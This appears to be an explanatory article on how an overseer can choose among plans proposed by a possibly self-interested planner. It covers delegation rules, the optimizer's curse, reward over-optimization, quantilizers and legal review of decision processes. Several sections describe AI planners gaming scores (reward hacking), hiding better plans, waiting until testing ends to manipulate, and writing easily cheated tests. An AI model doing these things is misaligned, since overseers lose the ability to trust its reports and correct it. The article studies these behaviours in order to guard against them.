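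In this version, the overseer should take each plan's value, subtract the cost of investigating the plan divided by its chance of being feasible, and compare the result with the threshold. For example, if a plan would be worth 80 points, has a 50% chance of being feasible and costs 10 points to investigate, it counts as 80 − 10 ÷ 0.5 = 60. This is the number z that Weitzman's rule gives the plan. With a suitable threshold for these numbers, the overseer again gets at least half of what it would get by doing the best possible search itself, after subtracting all investigation costs. If the planner can investigate only a limited number of plans, the guaranteed share falls to about 32%.

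### When checking a plan is expensive

A manager can add up points in seconds, but finding out what a plan for reorganizing a hospital is worth may take weeks. If the overseer doesn't check, the planner can exaggerate the plan's value. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies an overseer who knows how likely each possible value of a plan is, but has to pay to learn the actual value.

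Under these conditions, no rule guarantees any fixed share of the best plan's value. If inspecting a plan costs as much as a good plan is worth, for example, the overseer may have to choose blindly. Hajiaghayi and colleagues therefore compare simple rules with the best rule that any overseer could use under the same conditions. They find that the overseer needs only two rules, if asking the planner for a proposal is free:

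- Ask for a proposal, inspect it and accept it if its value passes a threshold.
- Ignore the planner and adopt the plan with the highest expected value, without inspecting anything.

The overseer works out which of the two rules has the higher average and uses that one, which guarantees at least a third of what the best possible rule would achieve. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove this by showing that the best possible rule yields at most a + b, where a is the highest expected value of any single plan and b is the average value of the best plan after subtracting the cost of inspecting it. The second rule yields a, and the first yields at least b ÷ 2. If the better of the two yields M, then a is at most M and b is at most 2M, so the best possible rule yields at most 3M. If every inspection costs the same, the guaranteed share rises from a third to a half.

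In the three-candidate example, suppose each inspection deducts 10 points from the overseer's score and the planner's preferences are unrelated to the overseer's. With a threshold of 50, the overseer averages 7/8 × (75 − 10), or about 57 points, compared with 50 from adopting one of the three plans at random. If an inspection deducts 20 points, the average with the threshold falls to about 48, and the overseer should pick a plan at random without inspecting it. The calculation assumes that a planner without an acceptable plan says so. If it submitted a bad plan anyway, the overseer would lose the points for the inspection and gain nothing.

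Neither rule is good enough alone. An overseer who always inspects wastes effort when each inspection takes a lot of work. If the overseer never asks the planner, it can miss much of the available value when only one of many similar plans is valuable, because the planner knows which one. Hajiaghayi and colleagues also study the case where asking the planner takes effort. They can guarantee a constant share when this effort is small or large enough, but the cases in between remain unsolved.

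### When the planner can hide evidence but not invent it

Sometimes the overseer can't inspect a plan but can ask for evidence. A company hiring a programmer, for example, can require certificates. The people recommending a candidate can leave out a certificate, but they can't easily produce one that the candidate never earned. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) models this situation with a planner who can make a plan look worse than it is, but not better. In the model, the overseer has to adopt one of the available plans, so it can't threaten to reject them all.

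If the planner could lie freely, its claims would be useless. Whatever rule the overseer announced, the planner would say whatever got it the plan it liked best among those the rule could select. If the planner's preferences were unrelated to the overseer's, the overseer would do no better than picking a plan at random.

When the planner can't exaggerate a plan's value, the overseer can do better by setting a threshold. The overseer names one plan as the default, which the planner may always choose, and allows any other plan only with evidence that its value meets the threshold. Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that such a rule is the best possible when there are two plans. If the planner's preferences are also unrelated to the overseer's, the threshold should equal the average value of a plan. For example, if plans are equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100, the threshold is 50, and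 the overseer's average rises from 50 to 56.25.

For more plans, the paper gives a formula for the best threshold but only conjectures that no other kind of rule does better. With three plans, the formula gives a threshold of about 55 and an average value of 60.5. With 100 plans, the threshold is about 90 and the average value about 90.5. An overseer with many plans to choose from can therefore get close to the best possible value even if it can't check anything beyond the evidence.

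Three plans give 60.5 points, fewer than the 65.6 in the earlier example, even though the threshold there was only 50. The difference comes from the overseer's power to reject every plan. If the overseer lacks that power, the planner can always fall back on the default, even when it is bad for the overseer.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers also find that, in a standard statistical model with two plans, the overseer should set a lower threshold, and so accept more proposals, when the planner's preferences are more similar to the overseer's. Economists call this the *ally principle*.

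### Setting a threshold without a forecast

Most of these rules require some idea of how good the available plans are, which an overseer facing a new kind of problem may not have. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that with a single planner, no rule that ignores the distribution of values can guarantee a fixed share of the best plan's value. Whatever threshold the overseer sets, every plan might fall below it, leaving the overseer with nothing.

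Guo and Shmaya avoid this problem by measuring the loss in points instead of as a share. They define *regret* as the value of the best plan the planner had, minus the value the overseer gets. The overseer looks for the rule that minimizes the largest possible regret. To find it, the overseer only has to know the highest value a plan could have.

If that value is 100, the overseer should accept any plan worth at least 50. If the planner has such a plan, the overseer gets at least 50 of a possible 100. If it doesn't, the overseer gets nothing, but any plan it missed was worth less than 50. Either way, the overseer's regret is at most 50. No other fixed rule guarantees a lower maximum regret, because the planner's favorite plan may be worth exactly 50. An overseer who accepts that plan may miss one worth 100 that the planner withheld, and an overseer who rejects it may be rejecting the only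 plan there is.

This gives the overseer another use for a bound. In the repair example, no plan can be worth more than 94 points, so with a threshold of 47 the manager's regret is at most 47. That is a poor guarantee, but it assumes the manager has nothing to fall back on. Suppose the manager has already drafted a plan to do A and C, worth 74. By the same reasoning, the threshold should be 84, halfway between 74 and 94. If the planner proposes a plan that passes, the manager misses at most 94 − 84 = 10 points. If no plan passes, the planner's best plan was worth less than 84, so the manager misses less than 10 points by using the 74-point draft.

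With this threshold, a planner that knows both better plans but prefers B, C and D has to propose A and B. If the planner knows only B, C and D, the manager keeps the draft and loses 7 points. A better draft or a tighter bound would reduce the largest possible loss further.

### Two proposals and a coin toss

The overseer can do better by leaving some decisions to chance. Guo and Shmaya first look at a planner that may propose only one plan. If the planner gains at least half as much from any plan as from the one it would like most, the overseer can reduce its largest possible regret from 50 to 33. It accepts every plan worth at least 67 and accepts the others with a probability that falls as the planner's gain rises, reaching one half at the largest possible gain. The planner then has no reason to propose such a plan over one that is much better for the overseer.

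The improvement is larger if the planner may propose several plans. Suppose the planner has a favorite plan, worth 50 to the overseer, and another that it gains nothing from, worth 100 to the overseer. The overseer announces that if it receives only the favorite, it will toss a coin to decide whether to accept that plan. If it receives both, it will toss a coin to choose between them. The favorite has a 50% chance either way, so the planner loses nothing by including the other plan. The overseer then gets 75 on average instead of 100. If the favorite is the only plan the planner has, the overseer gets 25 on average instead of 50. Its regret is 25 in both cases.

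Guo and Shmaya prove that a rule of this kind keeps the overseer's regret to at most 25 points in every situation, and that no rule can guarantee less if the overseer knows only the highest possible value. When the planner proposes a single plan, the overseer always accepts it if it is worth at least 75. Otherwise, the overseer accepts it with probability 25 ÷ (100 − value), which gives the 50% in the example. The planner never has to propose more than two plans, the one it most wants to put forward and the one best for the overseer.

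If the overseer knows exactly how many plans the planner has and can check all of them, it doesn't need a lottery. As Guo and Shmaya point out, an overseer that is sure there are three plans can demand to see all three and reject everything if any is missing. It can then take the best one, for an average of 75 in the three-candidate example. This is harder with an AI planner, which may be able to reach the required number by submitting slight variations of a single plan.

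### Keeping to the rule

All of these rules require the overseer to reject plans that it would be better off accepting. In the repair example with a threshold of 84, a manager who receives B, C and D has to reject a plan worth 81 points and use a draft worth 74. If the planner expects the manager to accept B, C and D anyway, it will propose them even when it knows of A and B, and the threshold has no effect. The coin toss is even harder to keep to, because the overseer sometimes has to adopt the worse of two available plans. Guo and Shmaya show that if the overseer can commit to rejecting plans but not to adopting the worse of two, it gets no benefit from allowing several proposals.

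Companies can make some proposals less likely to succeed without deciding at random. Guo and Shmaya describe an example from a 1986 study of large manufacturers, in which an employee has several ideas for cutting energy costs but can propose only one. A larger project needs enthusiastic support from several managers, who care more about new markets than about saving energy. The employee expects them to reject it, so he proposes a small one. He knows the odds from watching what happened to his colleagues' proposals. A planner can learn in the same way that an overseer keeps to its rules.

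An overseer that makes many similar decisions can also adjust its threshold as it learns, much as Simon expected people to adjust their aspiration levels. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe research on an overseer that estimates the distribution of plans' values from repeated dealings with the same planner. Over time, it can do nearly as well as if it had used the best fixed rule from the start, provided that small differences between plans don't make large differences to their values. But the overseer sees only the plans that the planner chooses to propose, so a planner that thinks ahead can hold back its better plans at first to make the overseer expect less and lower its threshold.

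## When the overseer's scores are wrong

An overseer's scores are usually estimates. In the repair example, A scored 50 points but may really be worth 40. When an overseer picks the highest-scored plan out of many, part of that plan's lead probably comes from an error in its favor. The kind of errors in the scores determines whether this is a reason to settle for a lower-scored plan.

### The optimizer's curse

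Suppose an overseer has 100 plans whose true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of them are within 10 points of the average. The overseer's scores contain independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have the same standard deviation. On average, the top-scored plan scores about 35 points above the average plan, but its true value is only about 18 points higher.

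*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. It occurs even if the errors average zero over all the plans, because an overestimated plan is more likely to score highest. In a simulation with three equally good options, the chosen one fell short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. When each option was one standard deviation better than the next, the shortfall was 0.54, and the best option was chosen 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the second shortfall from the 0.22 given in the original paper.

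In the example with 100 plans, the overseer should still choose the top-scored plan. That choice gains about 18 points over a random one, while choosing at random from the ten highest-scored plans gains about 12. The statistician Andrew Gelman likewise says in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't make the decision a bad one.

The curse does matter when the overseer compares a score with something else, such as a threshold or the cost of carrying out the plan. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each score toward the average according to how unreliable it is. With normal distributions, the expected lead of a plan over the average is

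its lead in score × (variance of true values) ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors).

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the fraction here is 100 ÷ (100 + 100), or one half. An overseer who wants a plan truly worth 20 points more than average should therefore require a score 40 points above average.

The correction can also change which plan ranks first if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one plan scores 30 points above average with an error standard deviation of 20, and another scores 20 above average with an error standard deviation of 5. The first plan's expected lead over the average is 30 × 0.2 = 6 points and the second's is 20 × 0.8 = 16, so the overseer should pick the second. Unusual plans probably need the largest corrections, because the overseer has little experience of scoring them.

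### Rare but enormous errors

Now suppose that one plan in 100 also has a gross scoring error, such as a misplaced decimal point, that adds anywhere from 100 to 10,000 points. Such a plan almost always beats every plan without a gross error, whatever it is really worth. These are the average true values of the top-scored plan, in points above the average plan:

| Plans compared | Ordinary errors only | With rare gross errors |
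|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| 25 | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | about 0 |

The overseer gains from considering more plans, up to about 25. Beyond that, the growing chance of a gross scoring error outweighs the gain. With 1,000 plans, about ten have gross scoring errors, and picking the top-scored plan does about as well as choosing at random.

In this case, the overseer does better by picking at random from the top-scoring tenth of plans than by taking the top-scored plan. About nine in ten of the plans in that tenth have no gross error. Their average true value, counting those with gross errors, is about 11 points, compared with 6.5 for the top-scored plan out of 100 and 0 out of 1,000.

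Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose the overseer picks at random from the plans that score above some threshold, and the errors are independent of the true values and heavy-tailed, with a sufficiently heavier tail than the values. As the threshold rises, the average true value of an accepted plan approaches that of a plan picked at random from all plans. If the errors instead have very light tails, as normal errors do, and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of an accepted plan rises without limit.

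Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard in training language models, which is to penalize a model for departing from its original behavior as it learns to get high scores. The penalty depends on how probable each kind of answer becomes, so a very rare change adds little to it. If one answer in every 100,000 is scored 1,000,000 points too high, the model's average score rises by 10, although its answers are no better. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a model's average score can rise without limit while the penalty shrinks toward zero.

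Kwa and colleagues also tested two *reward models*, programs that predict how highly people would rate an answer. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. Both reward models are now old, and Kwa and colleagues warn that later ones could have heavier tails. They also doubt that real errors are independent of true quality. The measurements below support that doubt, since they show that a language model's answers can get worse as their scores rise, which light-tailed, independent errors couldn't cause.

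### Planners that find the errors

Scoring errors are no longer random when a planner can cause them. Suppose a planner has ten hours. Each hour spent improving the plan adds 2 points to both its score and its true value, while each hour spent making the description more persuasive adds 3 points to the score and nothing to the value. A planner that maximizes its score spends all ten hours on the description, gaining 30 points in score and none in value, when it could have added 20 points of value by improving the plan. The planner doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because training that rewards high scores can produce the same behavior.

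In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. They used one reward model to choose or train for better answers, and a separate reference model to stand in for true quality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces their main chart, in which the gap between the two models' scores shows the degree of *over-optimization*. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap grows predictably as optimization gets stronger. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last.

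The simplest way to optimize is *best-of-n*, in which a model writes n answers and the highest-scored one wins. Researchers measure how far this moves the answers from the model's usual ones by

log n − (n − 1) ÷ n,

where log is the natural logarithm. In *APLOT* (2025), several reward models picked answers whose quality leveled off or fell once this number passed 2, which corresponds to about 19 answers. A reward model trained with the paper's own method kept improving over the whole range tested.

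*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models on 1,000 requests with up to 405 answers each. The standard model scored its chosen answers higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate reference model rated the standard model's choices lowest. An overseer who compared planners by their reported scores would have ranked the standard one first.

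Over-optimization also occurs when scores guide training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy *rubrics*, lists of criteria such as "well-organized" or a particular medical fact the answer should contain. GPT-4o mini judged the answers during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored answers to a different set of questions. The researchers couldn't afford to use Claude throughout because it cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

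On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A training judge that was too generous by a constant amount couldn't explain this divergence, because its score would still rise and fall with the quality of the answers. The stronger judge could be wrong too, but the trained model's answers had also become more repetitive and template-like.

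Yang and colleagues then hid a random 30 to 50% of the criteria from the training score at each step, so that no single criterion was always worth exploiting. On science questions, the stronger judge gave the largest model a final score of about 53%, compared with 46% without this change. The model's score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a larger decline in a model trained to answer legal questions. On 320 test questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones, lowering accuracy by 43 percentage points. The answers also gained citations and legal jargon and grew by an average of 86 words. An overseer who judged them by how professional they looked would have concluded that the model had improved.

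One response is to score the best plans more accurately. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome depends mainly on how accurately the reward model scores the best answers, not on its average accuracy. An overseer who can carefully review only some plans should therefore review the highest-scored ones. Another response, called pessimism, is to lower uncertain scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this approach to best-of-n.

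Tests with weak planners may not reveal deliberate manipulation of the scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several ways selecting for a score can go wrong, and suggests that ordinary random error shows up first. Manipulation tends to appear only when optimization is much stronger, and a planner that aims to manipulate the scores has a reason to wait until testing is over.

### Picking at random from the best

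The remedies so far improve the scores, but an overseer can also limit how much the planner relies on them. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed a planner called a *quantilizer* for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces her work, illustrates the danger with a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

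A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a source of plans that the overseer trusts on average, such as plans people have written for similar jobs. It ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random. It picks each plan in the top fraction with probability P ÷ q, where P is the plan's probability in the base distribution, and never picks a plan outside that fraction. If several plans tie at the cutoff, they share what is left of the fraction. No plan is therefore more than 1/q times as likely to be picked as it was in the base distribution.

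Suppose each plan also has a cost c that the scores leave out, such as damage nobody thought of. If c is never negative, then

expected cost of the quantilizer's choice ≤ sum of (P ÷ q) × c = (1/q) × expected cost in the base distribution.

With q = 10%, the expected hidden harm is at most ten times what it would be if the overseer picked a plan at random from the base distribution. The proof doesn't use the scores, so the guarantee holds however wrong they are.

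For example, suppose the base distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely plans. One of them skips a safety inspection and would cause 200 points of damage, but it gets the highest score because it appears to save so much time. Apart from the damage, it is worth as much as an average plan. The other 999 have accurate scores, with true values that vary by a standard deviation of 10. The averages for different choices of q are:

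| Fraction q | Chance of the harmful plan | Gain over an average plan | Expected damage | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 1% | 17.4 | 2 | 15.4 |
| 1% | 10% | 24.1 | 20 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 | 200 | −200 |

The last row shows the planner that always takes the highest score. In every row, the expected damage is exactly 1/q times the base distribution's 0.2 points, so the bound can't be improved. Of these values of q, 10% is best, but an overseer would have to know about the harmful plan to work that out. If the plan did 5,000 points of damage, the expected damage at 10% would be 50 points, and even at 50% it would be 10 points, more than the gain.

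Random choice among good plans has another justification. If any single plan could contain the hidden harm, an overseer who wants to keep the expected harm to at most 1/q times its base level must not let any plan become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. To get the highest average score within that limit, the planner should act as a quantilizer, giving the highest-scored plans as much probability as the limit allows, then the next highest, until no probability remains.

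Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the n plans drawn, so it becomes at most n times as likely as in the base distribution. An overseer who takes the best of ten plans from a trusted source therefore multiplies the expected hidden harm by at most ten. With 405 plans, the bound is a factor of 405, which may be no protection.

The guarantee also weakens if the planner chooses each step separately. Suppose a disaster requires five particular steps in a row, and the planner quantilizes each step with q = 10%. Each step can become ten times as likely, so the disaster can become 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely. A planner that ranks complete plans avoids this, but it has to find good complete plans in the base distribution.

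### Aiming for a target

A planner can also aim for a moderate value instead of the highest. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe an algorithm for this in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The overseer sets a target range, or *aspiration*, for the average total of some measure, and the planner keeps it within that range without maximizing anything.

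The algorithm can handle several measures at once, but it is easiest to follow with one. Working backward from the end of the task, the planner first calculates the lowest and highest average totals it can still reach from each situation and after each action. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose any action, for whatever reason.
2. Find the totals that are still reachable after that action. If the target range doesn't fit within them, move it by the smallest distance that makes it fit, and shrink it if necessary.
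3. If the range moved down, choose a second action for which it would stay in place or move up, and vice versa.
4. Pick one of the two actions at random, with probabilities that bring the average back into the original range. Make the first action as likely as possible.
5. See what happens, adjust the target to the new situation and start again.

Suppose a building manager wants roof work worth 45 to 55 points on average. The average total can be 20 to 40 if the team patches the roof, or 60 to 90 if it replaces the roof. The planner chooses patching because it is easy to undo, and this choice moves the target down to 30–40. Replacing the roof would move the target up to 60–70. If the planner tosses a coin between the two, the average returns to 45–55.

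If the coin selects replacement, the materials are equally likely to arrive early or late. The team can reach 80 to 110 points if the materials arrive early and 40 to 70 if they arrive late. The planner aims for 80 to 90 in the first case and 40 to 50 in the second, so the average stays at 60 to 70. Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the overall average within the original target, provided the target is reachable and the planner's model of the world is correct.

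The free choice in step 1 lets the planner favor cautious actions, such as those that have few side effects, resemble what people usually do, or don't lead to situations where a malfunction could cause chaos. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing these measures of safety too, because they can be flawed. They suggest choosing at random, with higher probabilities for safer actions.

The guarantee covers only the average. In the roof example, the total can easily be 35 or 85, both outside the target range. The planner can reduce this variation by preferring actions whose reachable totals are close to the target, which also helps against large scoring errors. In the earlier example with rare errors of 100 points or more, a random plan that scores 20 to 30 points above average has practically no chance of containing such an error, and is worth about 12 points more than average. But the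 overseer also gives up any plan that really is worth 50 points more than average.

### Can a limited planner still cause harm?

An ordinary satisficer, which accepts any plan above a threshold, may offer little protection because the threshold doesn't exclude extreme plans. If the manager asks for at least 75 points, a plan with a falsely inflated score of 10,000 passes. A plan to build a second AI system that maximizes the score also passes, because that system would very likely reach 75.

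A quantilizer avoids this if the base distribution rarely includes such plans. If one in a million human-written plans involves building a maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 10% picks such a plan at most once in 100,000 tries. An aspiration with an upper limit also rules out plans that push the average too high, but it doesn't rule out dangerous ways of hitting the target, so the planner still needs to choose its actions cautiously.

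The quantilizer's safety therefore depends on its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe, but also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Plans written by people are one possible source. A distribution that gives every possible plan equal probability would be much worse, because it would include many plans no sensible person would propose.

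Trusted plans may also be mediocre. Suppose the manager uses the twenty repair proposals from the earlier section as the base distribution. They average 68 points. A quantilizer that keeps the top half raises the average to 78.2, and one that keeps the top 30% always proposes B, C and D, which scores 81. Neither can propose A and B together, because none of the twenty proposals combines them. The overseer can add plans from other planners, but each new source has to be trustworthy too.

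Choosing at random doesn't help much if most high-scored plans share a flaw. In the legal study, training generally made the answers longer and more full of jargon, so an overseer who picked at random from the most professional-looking ones would probably still have been misled. The bound on hidden harm would still hold, but a tenfold increase in a common flaw can be serious.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) object that satisficers and quantilizers reduce performance by restricting all of an AI system's planning. They don't expect the safety benefit to justify that loss, and they note that most methods of this kind haven't been tested in the most advanced AI systems. In an online discussion of a post by the research organization Forethought, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer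 at all is an open problem.

The objection is a judgment rather than a measurement, but the example with 100 plans shows roughly how much the overseer could lose. If the scores contain only ordinary errors, an overseer who picks at random from the top tenth gains about 12 points, compared with 18 for the top-scored plan. With 1,000 plans, the random pick still gains about 12, but the top-scored plan gains 23. The overseer therefore loses more by limiting the planner when the planner is better at searching. With rare gross errors, the comparison reverses, and the limit becomes more valuable as the search widens.

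An overseer can therefore save limits on optimization for cases where the scores are doubtful. A manager has little reason to choose a plan at random after measuring each repair's value, since the points can simply be added up. There is a much better reason to do so if the manager has to judge plans by the planner's own descriptions, especially if a bad plan could do serious damage.

Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about *myopic training with approval*, which limits how far ahead training rewards a system for planning. Suppose an AI system writes tests for a program and then the program itself. If training rewards it when the program passes, it can learn to write tests that are easy to cheat. Under myopic training, the reward for the tests depends only on how useful they look to an overseer, not on whether the program later passes. The system then gains nothing by preparing a cheat in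 advance, even one the overseer wouldn't have noticed. In experiments with language models, this prevented such multi-step cheating. It can also reduce performance, because a system trained this way may not learn useful long-term plans whose value the overseer can't see.

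## Checking the search that produced the plan

An overseer without a tight bound can still ask the planner for evidence that it searched well, in the form of a record of which alternatives it considered, why it rejected each one and how much effort it spent. This is appropriate evidence for the claim that a plan is the best available, because that claim depends on the time, information and planners at hand.

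Suppose the planner in the repair example proposes B, C and D and submits this record of a one-minute search:

| Rejected plan | Value | Staff-days | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C and D | 95 | 11 | Over budget |
| A and C | 74 | 8 | Worth less than 81 |
| A and B | 86 | 11 | Over budget |

The manager can check every line of the record. A and B take 5 + 4 = 9 days, not 11, so the planner rejected a better plan by mistake. If the record had left out A and B, a manager who noticed the omission could have asked why.

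A record of the search can reveal that the search was poor, but it can't prove that no better plan exists unless its reasons cover every alternative. The running time is also useful, because knowing how hard a planner searched may matter more than knowing what it gains from its proposal.

Courts and regulators often judge decisions by evidence of this kind, because they can't tell what the best decision would have been.

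### Selling a company

Delaware courts normally defer to a company's directors. But when directors sell control of the company, they must seek the best value reasonably available to the shareholders, and courts review their decisions more closely. Lawyers call this obligation the *Revlon duty*, after a 1986 case. The shareholders can sell control only once, so they can't make up for a bad price later.

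A *fairness opinion* is a letter in which an investment bank states that a price is fair to the shareholders, usually because it falls within the bank's estimated range for the company's value. A price of $70 a share can be fair in this sense even if another buyer would pay $80. The letter is evidence that the deal is acceptable, but to judge whether it is the best available, the directors also need evidence about other buyers.

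The directors of Paramount, a film and publishing company, neglected that second kind of evidence. In September 1993 they agreed to merge with the media company Viacom and promised not to look for other buyers. If Paramount accepted a rival offer, it would owe Viacom $100 million, and Viacom could also buy about a fifth of Paramount's shares at $69.14 each or take the profit on them in cash. Eight days later QVC, a television shopping company, proposed a merger worth about $80 a share. By late October Viacom's option was worth over $200 million, so accepting a rival offer would have cost Paramount more than $300 million, or over $2.50 a share.

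QVC sued that month. Over the next few weeks, Viacom raised its offer to $85 and QVC raised its to $90. Paramount's directors turned QVC down because its offer had too many conditions. They hadn't asked QVC about those conditions, because they believed their promise to Viacom forbade it. QVC's lawsuit was combined with others by some shareholders. In *Paramount Communications v. QVC Network* (1994), the Supreme Court of Delaware upheld an order that blocked the share option and other steps favoring Viacom.

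The directors had to prove that they were adequately informed and acted reasonably. A court examines how they reached their decision, what information they used, and whether the decision was reasonable in the circumstances. It looks for "a reasonable decision, not a perfect decision", so it will uphold the directors' choice of one of several reasonable offers even if the judges would have chosen another. Directors can look for alternatives by holding an auction or canvassing the market, but the Supreme Court of Delaware doesn't require any particular method.

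Paramount's directors failed on both process and result. They had a serious alternative in front of them and didn't examine it properly, which was enough to fault them without showing that QVC's offer was the best possible one. Even their one numerical comparison of the offers used the securities' current market prices, not their value when shareholders would receive them.

### Making work safe enough

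British employers have to reduce many risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case, from 1949, was about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Under the test it set, an employer may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

The Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, publishes the guidance that its inspectors use to apply this test. They compare each option with the present situation. For example, suppose a factory could make a dangerous machine safer in three ways:

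| Option | Cost | Value of the harm prevented | Cost ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | £20,000 | £15,000 | 1.3 |
| Enclosure | £60,000 | £25,000 | 2.4 |
| New machine | £900,000 | £30,000 | 30 |

An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject all three. If a ratio of 30 is grossly disproportionate and 2.4 isn't, the factory has to build the enclosure, because it must take the safest option whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate. It can't choose the guard just because the guard is cheaper, or skip the enclosure because it can't afford it. HSE has no formula for when a ratio becomes grossly disproportionate, but it expects employers to accept a higher ratio when the risk is greater.

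As in Delaware, whoever made the decision has to defend it. An employer on trial must satisfy the jury that it did everything reasonably practicable. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act*, a law firm's note on one prosecution, quotes the appeal judge's view that the employer may support its case with evidence of how likely the accident was.

Most cases never reach a jury. Inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with recognized good practice, so neither side has to repeat analysis that others have already done. Large or unusual installations often have no established practice to compare against, and some operators have to submit a *safety case*, a document that sets out the risks and how they will control them. HSE can reject it if the design doesn't reduce risks far enough. Its inspectors use their own knowledge of other possible designs, so an operator who leaves a safer design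 out of the document may still be rejected.

The test may soon change for the nuclear industry. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK Supreme Court called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the law in a 2011 case, and a government taskforce later proposed asking simply what is proportionate to the risk. In March 2026 the UK government instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which it intends to do by the end of the year. ONR (2026), the nuclear regulator, is also revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases.

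Part of the government's complaint is that safety cases have become too detailed and that consultants write them to tick boxes for regulators. The same could easily happen with AI planners. They can write hundreds of pages about a search with very little work, so the length of a record is poor evidence of effort.

### Alternatives to a railroad

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before they build, fund or approve certain large projects. According to Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* (2025), the statement must identify technically and economically feasible alternatives. But the agency doesn't have to choose the least harmful one. The Supreme Court described NEPA as a "purely procedural statute", as quoted by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

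Under NEPA, people who object to a project have to convince a court that the agency's review was inadequate. The Supreme Court made this harder in 2025, in a case about an 88-mile railroad in Utah's Uinta Basin. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the justices ruled 8–0 that a lower court hadn't given the agency the substantial deference it was due. They also held that the agency didn't have to study the effects of projects separate from the railroad in time and place.

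An inadequate review may no longer stop a project. According to the law firm Schwabe, courts should leave an approval in place unless the agency would probably refuse it after a proper review. Commentators at Columbia Law School were unsure whether the Court had clarified the old standards, modified them or announced new ones.

Ignoring harmless gaps is sensible. If the planner in the repair example forgot to consider B and C, worth 60 points, its record is incomplete, but the omission doesn't change its choice. Deference is harder to justify when the omitted plan might have been better, since a judge who defers to the agency about what to study may never find out whether it was.

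An overseer who reviews an AI planner can choose who bears the burden of proof. The planner has far more information about its own search than the overseer does, so it usually makes sense to follow Delaware and Britain by rejecting a plan if the planner can't show that it searched thoroughly enough.

### Asking "why not?"

The overseer doesn't have to rely on the alternatives that the planner chose to list. It can name one and ask why the planner didn't use it. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turn such questions into a procedure:

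1. The overseer asks a *contrastive* question, one of the form "why this rather than that?" For example, a manager might ask why the plan doesn't include A.
2. A program adds the suggestion to the task as a constraint, so the plan must now include A.
3. The same planner solves the new task.
4. A separate program checks the new plan against the original task.
5. The overseer compares the two plans and their costs, and can then ask another question or add another constraint.

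The added constraint only rules out plans, so any plan for the new task is also feasible for the original one. If the new plan is better than the first proposal, the overseer can adopt it instead.

In the repair example, the manager can ask about each repair in turn. These are the best plans under each new constraint:

| Question about B, C and D | New constraint | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
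| Why not do A? | Include A | A and B | 86 |
| Why do B? | Leave out B | A and C | 74 |
| Why do C? | Leave out C | A and B | 86 |
| Why do D? | Leave out D | A and B | 86 |

Three of the four questions lead to the better plan. Any other plan differs from the proposal in at least one repair, so at least one of the four questions allows it. If the planner always finds the best plan under each constraint, four questions cover all the alternatives, and forty questions would cover the trillion combinations of forty repairs.

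However, the planner's answers may be no better than its original search. Asked to include A, it might return A and C, worth 74. The manager would conclude that including A lowers the plan's value by 7 points, when it could raise it by 5. The difference between the two values shows the true effect of a suggestion only if both plans are the best of their kind, and proving that is the problem the manager started with. Still, adding a constraint is easy to try and can lead the planner to search options it had skipped.

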